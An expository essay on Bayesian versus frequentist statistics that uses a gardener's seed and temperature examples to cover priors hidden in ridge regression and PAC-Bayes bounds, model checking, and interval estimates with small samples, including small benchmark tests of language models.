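While Bayesians use repeated sampling to test their models, many frequentist methods contain something that works like a prior. Ridge regression is a simple example. Suppose the gardener predicts each plant's height y from several features x, using a coefficient β for each feature. With many features and few plants, the best-fitting coefficients can be wildly large. Ridge regression prevents this by minimising

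(sum of squared errors) + λ × (sum of squared coefficients)

where λ is a positive number that sets the strength of the penalty.

A Bayesian can derive the same formula. Suppose the errors are independent and normal with variance σ², and each coefficient has a normal prior with mean 0 and variance τ². Up to a constant, the logarithm of the posterior is then

−(sum of squared errors)/(2σ²) − (sum of squared coefficients)/(2τ²)

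Multiplying the log posterior by −2σ² turns maximizing it into the ridge problem with λ = σ²/τ². A Bayesian who expects small coefficients uses a small τ, which makes the penalty stronger. For example, suppose a single feature has an ordinary estimate of 10/20 = 0.5. With σ = 1 and τ = 0.5, λ is 4 and the ridge estimate is 10/(20 + 4), or about 0.42.

The errors add up in the first term because the likelihood multiplies one factor per plant. So the Bayesian derivation explains the penalty but makes the same independence assumption as the usual frequentist derivation.

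The frequentist normally chooses λ by cross-validation and doesn't regard it as a belief, and it would sometimes be a strange one. In Tamano and Tomo's experiment, the normal prior that corresponds to the penalty narrows as the number of observations grows, although nobody's opinion before seeing the data should depend on how much data will arrive. Gelman and Shalizi think even Bayesians should see priors this way, as devices that stabilise estimates. They point out that most statisticians don't believe their models are true, so a prior that reflected their beliefs would give the whole model probability zero.

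A frequentist who uses a random-effects model to treat hospitals' effects as draws from a normal distribution makes the same assumption as a Bayesian with a hierarchical prior. The frequentist estimates the spread of the effects from the data, while the Bayesian gives it a prior of its own. Empirical Bayes makes the connection explicit by estimating a prior from many similar cases, such as a supplier's earlier sacks, and applying Bayes' rule to each of them.

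A reader commenting on the forum dialogue *On Frequentism and Bayesian Dogma* mentions Abraham Wald's complete class theorems. A method is admissible if no other method does at least as well whatever the truth is and better in some cases. Wald showed that, under certain conditions, every admissible method is a Bayesian method for some prior, or a limit of such methods. This gives frequentists a good reason to look for the prior implicit in a method. But the theorems take the sampling model as given, so they can't help someone who has wrongly assumed independence.

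### PAC-Bayes bounds

Priors can also appear in the guarantees of statistical learning theory. For 1,000 prediction rules, the union bound divided the permitted failure probability δ equally among the rules. The gardener could divide it unequally and give each rule a share w × δ, where the weights w add up to one and do not depend on the data. Hoeffding's inequality then implies that, with probability at least 1 − δ, every rule satisfies

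true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/w) + ln(1/δ)) / (2n))

With 530 seeds and δ = 0.05, the margin is about 0.06 for a favourite rule with a weight of 1/2, 0.10 for a rule with a weight of 1/1000, and 0.13 for a rule with a weight of one in a million. The weights act like a prior, and choosing the rule with the lowest bound trades fit against prior weight, as ridge regression does.

David McAllester's PAC-Bayes bounds (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct") extend this to infinite lists on which no single rule has a positive weight. The learner draws a rule at random from a distribution that may depend on the data, so it only needs to find a region of good rules, not a single one. The Kullback–Leibler divergence of this distribution from the prior replaces ln(1/w), apart from small extra terms. For example, if the learner draws from the prior restricted to a region that held 1%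 of the prior's weight, the divergence is ln 100.

In *Lucky Ockham*, a set of lecture slides by Grünwald, the weights express "luckiness" instead of belief. A learner who happened to put a high weight on a good rule gets a tight bound and an unlucky learner gets a loose one, but the bound is valid for both. A Bayesian credible interval has no such protection against a bad prior. However, the bound depends on the data being i.i.d., because it comes from Hoeffding's inequality.

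### Bayesian statistics as model testing

Gelman and Shalizi argue that in good Bayesian practice, a statistician proposes a model, uses Bayes' rule to work out its implications, compares these with the data, and replaces the model when they disagree. This resembles Karl Popper's account of science, in which scientists test theories by their risky predictions and discard those that fail. Textbooks often describe Bayesian statistics differently, as a process in which evidence gradually raises the probability of the true hypothesis.

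Gelman's work on American voting is one of their examples. The first model assumed that income had the same effect on voting in every state. Graphs of the data and the fitted curves showed that this was wrong, so Gelman's group let the effect vary. They then found that rich and poor voters differed much more in poor states such as Mississippi than in rich ones such as Connecticut. After the 2008 election, the group wanted results for separate ethnic groups, but the new model failed there too, so they expanded it again. They never calculated the probability that a model was true.

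Gelman and Shalizi say that ordinary updating could not have done this. A Bayesian calculation assumes that one of the listed parameter values is exactly right, which the statistician does not believe. Adding a "none of the above" hypothesis doesn't solve the problem, because the statistician would have to specify how probable the data are under it, and that choice would strongly affect the posterior. They conclude that the statistician has to step outside the model to test it and that this step isn't Bayesian.

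Kruschke (2013), in *Posterior predictive checks can and should be Bayesian*, replies that the check should lead to a larger Bayesian model. He simulated 50 data points from a curve with occasional extreme errors and fitted a straight line. The curvature was visible in a plot, but when he measured it with a statistic based on four of the points, the posterior predictive p-value was 0.116, which would not normally count against the line. He then added a term for curvature and allowed for extreme errors. This larger model clearly detected the curvature, with an estimate of 0.23 and a 95% credible interval from 0.20 to 0.26.

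Kruschke's p-value was weak partly because the statistic ignored 46 of the points, which supports the complaint that such statistics are arbitrary. An analyst who wants to reject a model can keep trying new statistics. But Kruschke knew which term to add only because he had looked at the plot. He suggests that noticing a pattern may itself be Bayesian, since some psychologists think perception weighs possible patterns by their prior probabilities.

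Every check can be seen as an approximation to updating in a larger model that the analyst hasn't written down. That is a reasonable ideal, but it doesn't help the analyst decide what to do when the current list of models fails. With the alternating outcomes, a learner who gave the Markov model a weight of 1% in advance needed no check. But a learner who thinks of the Markov model only after seeing 19 switches can't give it a prior unaffected by the data. And by Putnam's argument, every computable learner will miss some pattern that only an outside check could find.

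In *The humble Bayesian*, Morey, Romeijn and Rouder (2013) take a middle position. They keep the probabilities of hypotheses central to statistics but want Bayesians to ask whether those probabilities can support conclusions about the real world.

In *Rejoinder to discussion of 'Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics'*, Gelman and Shalizi (2013) admit that they have no settled rule for deciding when a mismatch between model and data is large enough to matter. They also accept Stephen Senn's point that choosing a model by its fit changes the statistical properties of the whole procedure. If the gardener tries five models and reports an interval from the one that passes the checks, the interval's coverage may differ from what that model implies. Gelman and Shalizi say they do not know how important this is. It is a frequentist question that a Bayesian who tests models in their way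 can't easily avoid.

### Assumptions that make theorems work

Frequentists also make assumptions they don't believe. In *The Role of Assumptions in Machine Learning and Statistics*, Wasserman (2015) warns that theorists often assume whatever they need to prove that a method works. Users then feel safe because there is a theorem, but they lack the time or background to see that the theorem's assumptions are implausible.

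Wasserman calls an assumption fragile if it can hold for one distribution and fail for another that no test could reliably distinguish from the first. Suppose two distributions differ by at most 1 in 40,000 in the probability of any event. With 100 independent observations, a test that wrongly rejects the first distribution 5% of the time can detect the second at most 10% of the time. Yet some theoretical guarantees for regression with many features hold under the first distribution and fail completely under the second. Linearity, constant noise and the assumption that only a few features matter are all fragile.

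Wasserman suggests using a model to construct a method without assuming that the model is true when studying how well the method works. Conformal prediction does this, and so does sample splitting, which uses half the data to choose a model and the other half to measure its errors. In an example with wine data, he used the first half to choose five features. From the second half, he got a 95% confidence interval of 0.46 to 0.53 for the prediction error, compared with 0.65 to 0.70 for a model with no features.

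His version splits the data at random and treats the observations as independent draws from one distribution, although he calls such methods assumption-free. With the hourly temperatures, a random split would put neighbouring hours in different halves, so the second half would not be a fair test. The gardener could instead cut the record at one point and leave a gap, but would then have to assume that the hours after the gap resemble the hours still to come.

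## What each approach can claim when data are few

Most ways of checking a model need data to spare. A gardener with 2,000 temperature readings can fit a model to half of them and test it on the other half, but one with 20 readings has only ten for each job. Small samples are common in research too. *Small Samples, Big Insights*, a comparison of statistical methods in psychology, cites a review in which about 40% of exploratory factor analyses used fewer than 200 people. (Factor analysis uses people's answers or test scores to estimate traits that nobody can measure directly.)

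Bayesians say that their answers are exact at any sample size, because the posterior follows from the prior and the likelihood by arithmetic. Gangsei and Vinje (2026), in *A closed form solution for Bayesian analysis*, contrast this with the usual frequentist methods for repeated measurements, which rely on approximations that can be unreliable in small samples. Frequentists say that their guarantees don't depend on a prior. This matters most when data are few, because the prior then has the most influence on a Bayesian's answer.

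### Three sprouts from three seeds

A gardener plants three seeds from a sack, and all three sprout. What can the gardener infer about θ, the probability that a seed from the sack will sprout?

The interval in most textbooks relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many i.i.d. observations is approximately normal. It extends on either side of the estimate by

1.96 × √(estimate × (1 − estimate)/n)

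The estimate is 1, so the formula gives zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 1. The bootstrap gives the same interval, because every resample also contains three sprouts.

Edwin Wilson proposed a better interval in 1927. It calculates the standard deviation from each candidate value of θ instead of from the estimate, and keeps the values that lie within 1.96 of their own standard deviations from the estimate. After three sprouts from three seeds, a value of θ stays in if

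(1 − θ)² ≤ 1.96² × θ(1 − θ)/3

Dividing both sides by 1 − θ leaves 1 − θ ≤ 1.28θ, so the interval runs from 0.44 to 1.

The exact interval, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, comes from the same procedure that gave 0.46 to 0.88 for 14 sprouts from 20 seeds. It excludes any θ at which three sprouts would happen less than 2.5% of the time. Its lower limit is 0.29, the value at which θ³ = 0.025.

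With the even prior, a Bayesian's posterior probability that θ lies below t is t⁴. Cutting off 2.5% of the probability at each end gives an interval from 0.40 to 0.99. A gardener who knows the supplier can use the earlier prior, equivalent to ten imaginary seeds of which seven sprouted, and get a narrower interval from 0.52 to 0.95.

| Method | 95% interval for θ |
|---|---|
| Textbook normal interval | 1 to 1 |
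| Wilson | 0.44 to 1 |
| Exact (Clopper–Pearson) | 0.29 to 1 |
| Credible, even prior | 0.40 to 0.99 |
| Credible, supplier's record as prior | 0.52 to 0.95 |

Even with three seeds, the exact interval has at least 95% coverage at every θ. But whatever the outcome, it contains every value between 0.29 and 0.71, so the experiment could never have ruled out any of them.

The credible intervals are narrower, and their coverage varies with θ. With the even prior, no possible result of three trials gives an interval that contains a θ above 0.994. If every seed in a merchant's best sacks sprouts, the interval for those sacks is always wrong. The supplier prior excludes a wider range of values, at the low end. Even if all three seeds fail, its interval starts at 0.28, so it can't contain the true value for a sack in which only 20% of seeds sprout. That is reasonable for this supplier, since only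 about one in 3,200 of its sacks would be that poor if the prior is right, but it would be a bad mistake with a different supplier.

Both credible intervals are exact, but they disagree. "Exact" describes the calculation, and the quality of the answer still depends on the prior and the likelihood. Wilson's interval is approximate, but it is hard to call it worse than the credible interval with the even prior. At θ = 0.94, for example, both have 83% coverage.

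Bayesian credible intervals and frequentist confidence intervals eventually coincide as data accumulate, provided that both schools use the same likelihood, the prior gives some weight to the region around the true value, and the usual technical conditions hold. *Frequentist properties of Bayesian methods*, a set of lecture slides by Breheny, presents this result, known as the Bernstein–von Mises theorem, and adds that the agreement is guaranteed only for large samples.

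Breheny compares four 90% intervals for the probability of an event, using 15 trials and true probabilities between 1% and 8%. The Bayesian interval generally comes closest to 90% coverage. The textbook interval performs very badly. If the true probability is 2%, the event never happens in 74% of experiments. In those experiments the interval shrinks to the single point zero and misses the true value, so coverage is only about 26%.

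### Small tests of language models

People who test language models often have few data because good questions are expensive to write. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025; "CLT" is the central limit theorem) lists several small tests, including a mathematics competition with 15 problems and a set of expert-written mathematics problems in which some categories had fewer than three problems. On a test of tool use with 20 questions, the textbook interval for a model's accuracy sometimes extended above 100% and sometimes had zero width.

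Simulation experiments compared the alternatives. Each experiment drew 100 values of a model's true accuracy and, for each value, simulated 200 data sets at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 questions). For each of the resulting 80,000 data sets, the experiment calculated several kinds of interval and checked whether each interval contained the true accuracy.

Even with 100 questions, the textbook 95% intervals covered the true accuracy only 92.5% of the time. Much of the shortfall comes from very good and very bad models. A model with a true accuracy of 98% answers all 100 questions correctly 13% of the time, and the interval then shrinks to the single point 100%, which excludes the true value. Bootstrap intervals also fell short of 95% coverage. Wilson's interval and the Bayesian interval with the even prior both did well at every sample size, so a frequentist has no reason to switch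 to Bayesian methods when the questions are i.i.d. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either one and consider the exact interval too wide.

When comparing two models, a Bayesian can give the probability that one is better, which a frequentist who treats the two accuracies as fixed can't do. Suppose one model answers three questions out of three correctly and another answers two out of three, on separate sets of questions. With a uniform prior on each model's accuracy, the probability that the first model is better is 11/14, or 79%.

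The methods differ more when questions come in clusters, such as several questions about one passage of text. A model that misunderstands the passage may get all of them wrong. Suppose a test has six passages with five questions each, and the correlation between answers about the same passage is 0.5. The variance of the average score is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3 times what it would be with independent answers, so the 30 questions give about as much information as ten independent ones. Clustered standard errors would rely on an estimate of the variation from only six passages.

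In the simulations of clustered questions, intervals based on clustered standard errors had poor coverage in small samples. Only a Bayesian model that gave each passage its own accuracy had the right coverage at every sample size. Bowyer and colleagues knew of no readily available frequentist method designed for such data.

This comparison favoured the Bayesian analysis, because the simulated accuracies came from the same prior that the analysis used. Credible intervals always have the right coverage on average over their own prior. The blog post *Bayesian inference completely solves the multiple comparisons problem* (2016) points out that their coverage can be wrong if the real distribution of effects differs from that prior.

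Bowyer and colleagues therefore also ran tests in which the prior was wrong. They kept the even prior but drew the true accuracies from narrower distributions, centred on 50%, 83% and 17%. With few i.i.d. questions, the Bayesian intervals were too wide, but this problem shrank fairly quickly as the number of questions grew. The clustered model's intervals stayed close to their stated coverage. Tests with accuracy fixed at 50%, 80% or 95% gave similar results.

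These results are reassuring about the even prior, but each mismatched distribution was narrower than the prior, which is the safer kind of mismatch. An analyst with a narrow prior in the wrong place would get intervals that are too narrow. The fixed-accuracy tests of clustered questions also drew the strength of the clustering from the distribution the analysis assumed. Like other hierarchical models, the one that handled the clusters well treats the passages themselves as i.i.d.

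### When a vague prior does harm

A flat prior can badly distort the estimate of a variance, because a variance has no upper limit. It has a more limited effect on the estimate of an accuracy, which has to lie between 0 and 1.

Suppose the gardener measures eight seedlings to find out how much their heights vary, and assumes that heights are normally distributed. With flat priors on the mean and the variance, the posterior mean of the variance is 7/3 times the usual sample variance, so on average it is 133% too high. Eight measurements are too few to rule out a very large variance, and the prior gives large variances a great deal of weight. With 80 seedlings, the posterior mean is only 5% too high on average.

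The gardener could instead use a prior that is flat on the logarithm of the variance, which seems just as neutral. With eight seedlings, the posterior mean is 40% too high on average. Yet the 95% credible interval is identical to the textbook confidence interval for a variance, so its coverage is exactly 95% despite the bias in the posterior mean.

*Analyzing small data sets using Bayesian estimation* simulated studies that followed the stress symptoms of eight burn survivors over time, using the default priors of the program Mplus. The estimates of the average starting level and rate of change were within about 3% of the true values, but the estimated variances between patients were 55%, 69% and 84% too high. The analysis detected a real linear trend in symptoms only 16% of the time, because no default prior can supply the information that more patients would.

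Smid, McNeish and colleagues (2020) reviewed many simulation studies of this kind in *Bayesian Versus Frequentist Estimation for Structural Equation Models in Small Sample Contexts*. Structural equation models extend factor analysis by relating the hidden traits to one another. The review concluded that with small samples, vague default priors can severely bias estimates, often more than frequentist methods do, and that only adding real prior information reduces this bias. It advises against naively switching to Bayesian methods just because a sample is small.

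Some default priors are extremely vague. According to *Dangers of the Defaults*, a tutorial on such models, the Mplus default for a regression coefficient is a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 100,000. Taken literally, this prior puts the probability that the coefficient lies between −100 and 100 below 0.1%, which nobody who studies test scores believes.

Zitzmann, Lüdtke and colleagues (2021) replied to the review in *On the Performance of Bayesian Approaches in Small Samples*, arguing that variability matters more than bias when samples are small. The three seeds illustrate their argument. If θ is 0.8, the share of seeds that sprout is an unbiased estimate with a mean squared error of 0.053. The Bayesian estimate with the even prior, (sprouts + 1)/5, is too low by 0.12 on average, but it varies so much less that its mean squared error is 0.034. However, if θ is 0.98, the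 Bayesian estimate's mean squared error is six times that of the unbiased estimate. Whether the lower variability is worth the bias therefore depends on which values of θ are likely, which is what a prior describes.

Simulations partly support both sides of this dispute. Lüdtke, Ulitzsch and Robitzsch (2021), in *A Comparison of Penalized Maximum Likelihood Estimation and Markov Chain Monte Carlo*, point out that ordinary frequentist estimation of factor models can produce impossible values in small samples, such as negative variances or correlations above 1. They found that the posterior mean estimated the correlation between two hidden traits more accurately in many conditions. Weakly informative priors, which rule out absurd values without expressing detailed knowledge, made the estimates more stable even when the priors were slightly wrong.

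Gangsei and Vinje studied a simpler problem, with 20 subjects measured four times each. Their exact Bayesian method gave much the same answers as the standard frequentist approximation it was meant to improve on. Across 1,000 simulated data sets, the intervals for the regression coefficients contained the true value 91% to 96% of the time with the Bayesian method and 93% to 94% with the frequentist one. The Bayesian estimate of the variance between subjects was 32% too high on average, against 8% for the frequentist estimate, but its mean squared error was smaller, 0.14 against 0.24.

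Default priors can also do better than a frequentist method. Wen and Li (2026), in *Bayesian inference of risk differences for multi-group bilateral data*, studied treatments of paired organs such as eyes, where one patient's outcomes depend on each other. With three groups of ten patients and unequal treatment effects, their textbook frequentist intervals had average coverage of 90% to 93%. One of their default priors gave 95% to 97% with narrower intervals. With 100 patients per group, the gap in coverage was under half a percentage point. But their frequentist interval was the type that has zero width in the three-sprout example, and a better one might have closed some of the gap.

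### When an informative prior helps

Vague priors have another weakness in fields where most effects are small and studies are noisy. Suppose a study estimates an effect of 2 with a standard error of 1. With a flat prior, the probability that the true effect is positive is 98%. But if the true effects in this field vary around zero with a standard deviation of 0.5, the correct probability is only 81%. Flat-prior 95% intervals still contain the true effect in 95% of all studies, but among studies that report an effect of 2, the interval, from 0.04 to 3.96, contains it only 79% of the time.

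*Improving the stability of bivariate correlations using informative Bayesian priors* found by simulation that the risk of reporting a correlation in the wrong direction, or of exaggerating it, stays high until samples approach 100. With a true correlation of 0.1 and 20 people, the estimate has the wrong sign about a third of the time. Informative priors reduced this instability, mainly in small samples.

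Informative priors usually come from earlier studies, whose participants may differ slightly from the people in the new study. Pitt and Goudie (2026), in *A Bayesian Prevalence Incidence Cure model for estimating survival*, tested the effect of such a difference by simulating the screening of women at high risk of cervical cancer. Some already had the disease at the start, some developed it later, and the rest never did. The simulated women resembled real patients aged 24 to 44, but the informative priors came from estimates for women aged 45 and over.

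With 40 patients, the informative priors reduced the bias of every parameter compared with vague priors, but for two of the seven parameters the intervals contained the true value less than 1% of the time. One of these parameters was the effect of the virus strain on the odds of never developing the disease compared with developing it later. Its prior was centred on 0 with a standard deviation of 0.05, and the true value was −0.76, about 15 standard deviations away. Only about four of the 40 patients would develop the disease later, so the data could do little to correct the prior.

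Yet the same model worked well for more practical questions. With 40 patients, intervals for the chance of remaining free of disease for ten years had 98% coverage with the informative priors and 91% with the vague ones, and the informative intervals were only about half as wide. With 400 patients, coverage was 77% with the informative priors and 96% with the vague ones. The informative estimate was too low by 0.027 at both sample sizes, but its interval extended about 0.08 on either side with 40 patients and only about 0.04 with 400, so it missed the true value more often in the larger sample.

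So a slightly wrong prior can help on balance with 40 patients but hurt with 400. With 4,000, the choice of prior made little difference. Pitt and Goudie also ran an existing frequentist method, which failed to produce estimates for 26 of the 500 small data sets and produced no intervals for another 46. That method assumed everyone eventually develops the disease, so its poor long-term forecasts aren't evidence against frequentist methods in general.

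### A network trained to imitate Bayes

A prior can also come from a computer program that generates simulated data. TabPFN, a neural network for predicting a missing column in a table, learned from many millions of simulated tables. A randomly chosen mechanism relating the columns generated each table. Given a new table, the network uses the complete rows to predict the missing entries without further training.

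An example with seeds shows why this imitates Bayesian prediction. Suppose someone draws θ from the even prior, simulates 21 seeds, and repeats this millions of times with a new θ each time. They train a network on these records to predict the last seed from the first 20, scoring it by log loss. Among the records with 14 sprouts in the first 20, the next seed sprouts in 15 cases out of 22. The network therefore minimises its loss by forecasting 15/22, which is the gardener's Bayesian forecast, although nobody programmed Bayes' rule into it.

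The approach works well on small tables. TabPFN's developers reported in a 2025 *Nature* article that, on tables of up to 10,000 rows, the network predicted categories better in 2.8 seconds than a combination of the strongest earlier methods did after four hours of tuning.

The simulated tables serve as the prior, so the network is most reliable on real tables that resemble them. Within each simulated table, the rows are independent draws from one mechanism, and the network ignores their order. Given the 20 alternating outcomes without a column for their position, it would make the same forecast as if they were shuffled. The user can add such a column, but first has to suspect that order matters.

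### What happens to frequentist guarantees

The exact interval for three seeds kept its guarantee by being very wide. Guarantees for prediction rules also become loose when data are few. With 20 seeds and 1,000 candidate rules, the finite-class bound allows the true error to exceed the training error by up to 0.51, so even a rule that made no mistakes on the 20 seeds might do worse than a coin toss. With three seeds the margin is 1.33, and because an error rate can't exceed 1, the bound doesn't rule out any value.

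A sharper calculation is possible when some rule makes no mistakes. A rule with a true error of ε gets 20 independent seeds right with probability (1 − ε)^20. By the union bound, the chance that any of 1,000 rules with an error of at least ε does so is at most

1,000 × (1 − ε)^20

This falls to 5% at ε = 0.39. The gardener can therefore be 95% confident, in the frequentist sense, that a rule with a perfect record on 20 seeds has a true error below 39%. If the gardener had chosen the rule in advance instead of searching through 1,000, the limit would be 14%. When data are few, considering fewer rules lowers the limit a great deal, and choosing those rules takes the same kind of knowledge as choosing a prior.

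Conformal prediction needs at least 19 past errors to give a bounded interval with guaranteed 95% coverage. With exactly 19, it uses the largest error. With 18, it would need the 19th smallest, which doesn't exist, so the only interval with the guarantee is unbounded. A gardener who accepts 90% coverage needs nine past errors.

Even with 19 seedlings, the guarantee is an average over many gardeners, each with their own 19. For i.i.d. data with no ties, the chance that a particular gardener's interval covers less than 90% of future seedlings is 0.9^19, or about 14%. The gardener can't tell from the scores whether this has happened.

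Either school can get a finite interval from fewer cases by assuming more. If five past errors come from a normal distribution with unknown mean and variance, the textbook 95% interval for the next error extends 3.04 sample standard deviations on either side of their average. A Bayesian with the usual vague prior gets the same interval. The interval is narrower because it assumes a normal distribution, and five errors are too few to confirm that assumption.

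### Testing independence with 20 observations

All the intervals for three sprouts, Bayesian or frequentist, treat the seeds as independent given θ. If the seeds shared one tray and had to sprout or fail together, the gardener would have only one observation. The exact interval would then start at 0.025 instead of 0.29, and the credible interval with the even prior would run from 0.16 to 0.99. The gardener cannot tell from three sprouts in three trials whether the seeds were independent or had to share the same fate.

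Twenty observations are better, but not by much. Suppose the gardener takes 20 hourly temperature readings and wants to test whether neighbouring readings are correlated. A standard test estimates this correlation and rejects independence at the 5% level if the estimate is larger in size than

1.96/√20 = 0.44

If the true correlation is 0.3, the estimate varies around roughly 0.3 with a standard deviation of about

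√((1 − 0.3²)/20) = 0.21

The estimated correlation exceeds 0.44 only about 26% of the time. The actual chance is probably a little lower, because such estimates tend to be too small in short series. So roughly three gardeners in four would find no significant correlation and might then assume independence.

If the correlation also fades by the same factor with each further hour, as in the earlier greenhouse example, the variance of the average is 1.8 times what it would be under independence. A 95% interval for the long-run mean that assumes independence, whether a confidence interval or a flat-prior credible interval, then contains the mean 86% of the time, so it misses nearly three times as often as it should.

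A gardener with 20 readings would probably miss the correlation, but with about 85 the test would detect it 80% of the time, and the gardener would probably correct for it. Without that correction, the interval would still have coverage of only about 85%.

A Bayesian can avoid the yes-or-no decision by giving some weight to independence and some to dependence. But the data are no more informative for the Bayesian. Even if the gardener knows the mean, the variance and the exact size of the possible correlation, each reading after the first adds on average

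−½ × ln(1 − 0.3²) = 0.047 nats

of evidence for dependence when it is real. Twenty readings give 0.90 nats, which corresponds to odds of about 2.5 to 1. A gardener who began with a 10% probability of dependence would typically end with about 21%, and one who began with 50% would end with about 71%. With 100 readings, the odds would typically be more than 100 to 1, and the two gardeners would nearly agree.

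With 20 readings, the width of the Bayesian's interval depends heavily on how probable dependence seemed beforehand. That is still better than assuming independence with certainty, because the interval reflects some of the doubt. A frequentist can similarly allow for the worst case by making the interval 1.34 times as wide, which keeps its coverage at 95% or more for any correlation between 0 and 0.3 that fades in this way. But the limit of 0.3 has to come from outside the data, as does the Bayesian's prior probability of 10% or 50%.

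Both schools most need independence when the sample is small, because each observation has a large effect on the conclusion. Small samples also provide the least evidence of independence, so how the data were collected is usually a better guide. A gardener who sowed three seeds in separate pots, in different parts of the greenhouse, has a reason to treat them as nearly independent that no test on three outcomes could provide.
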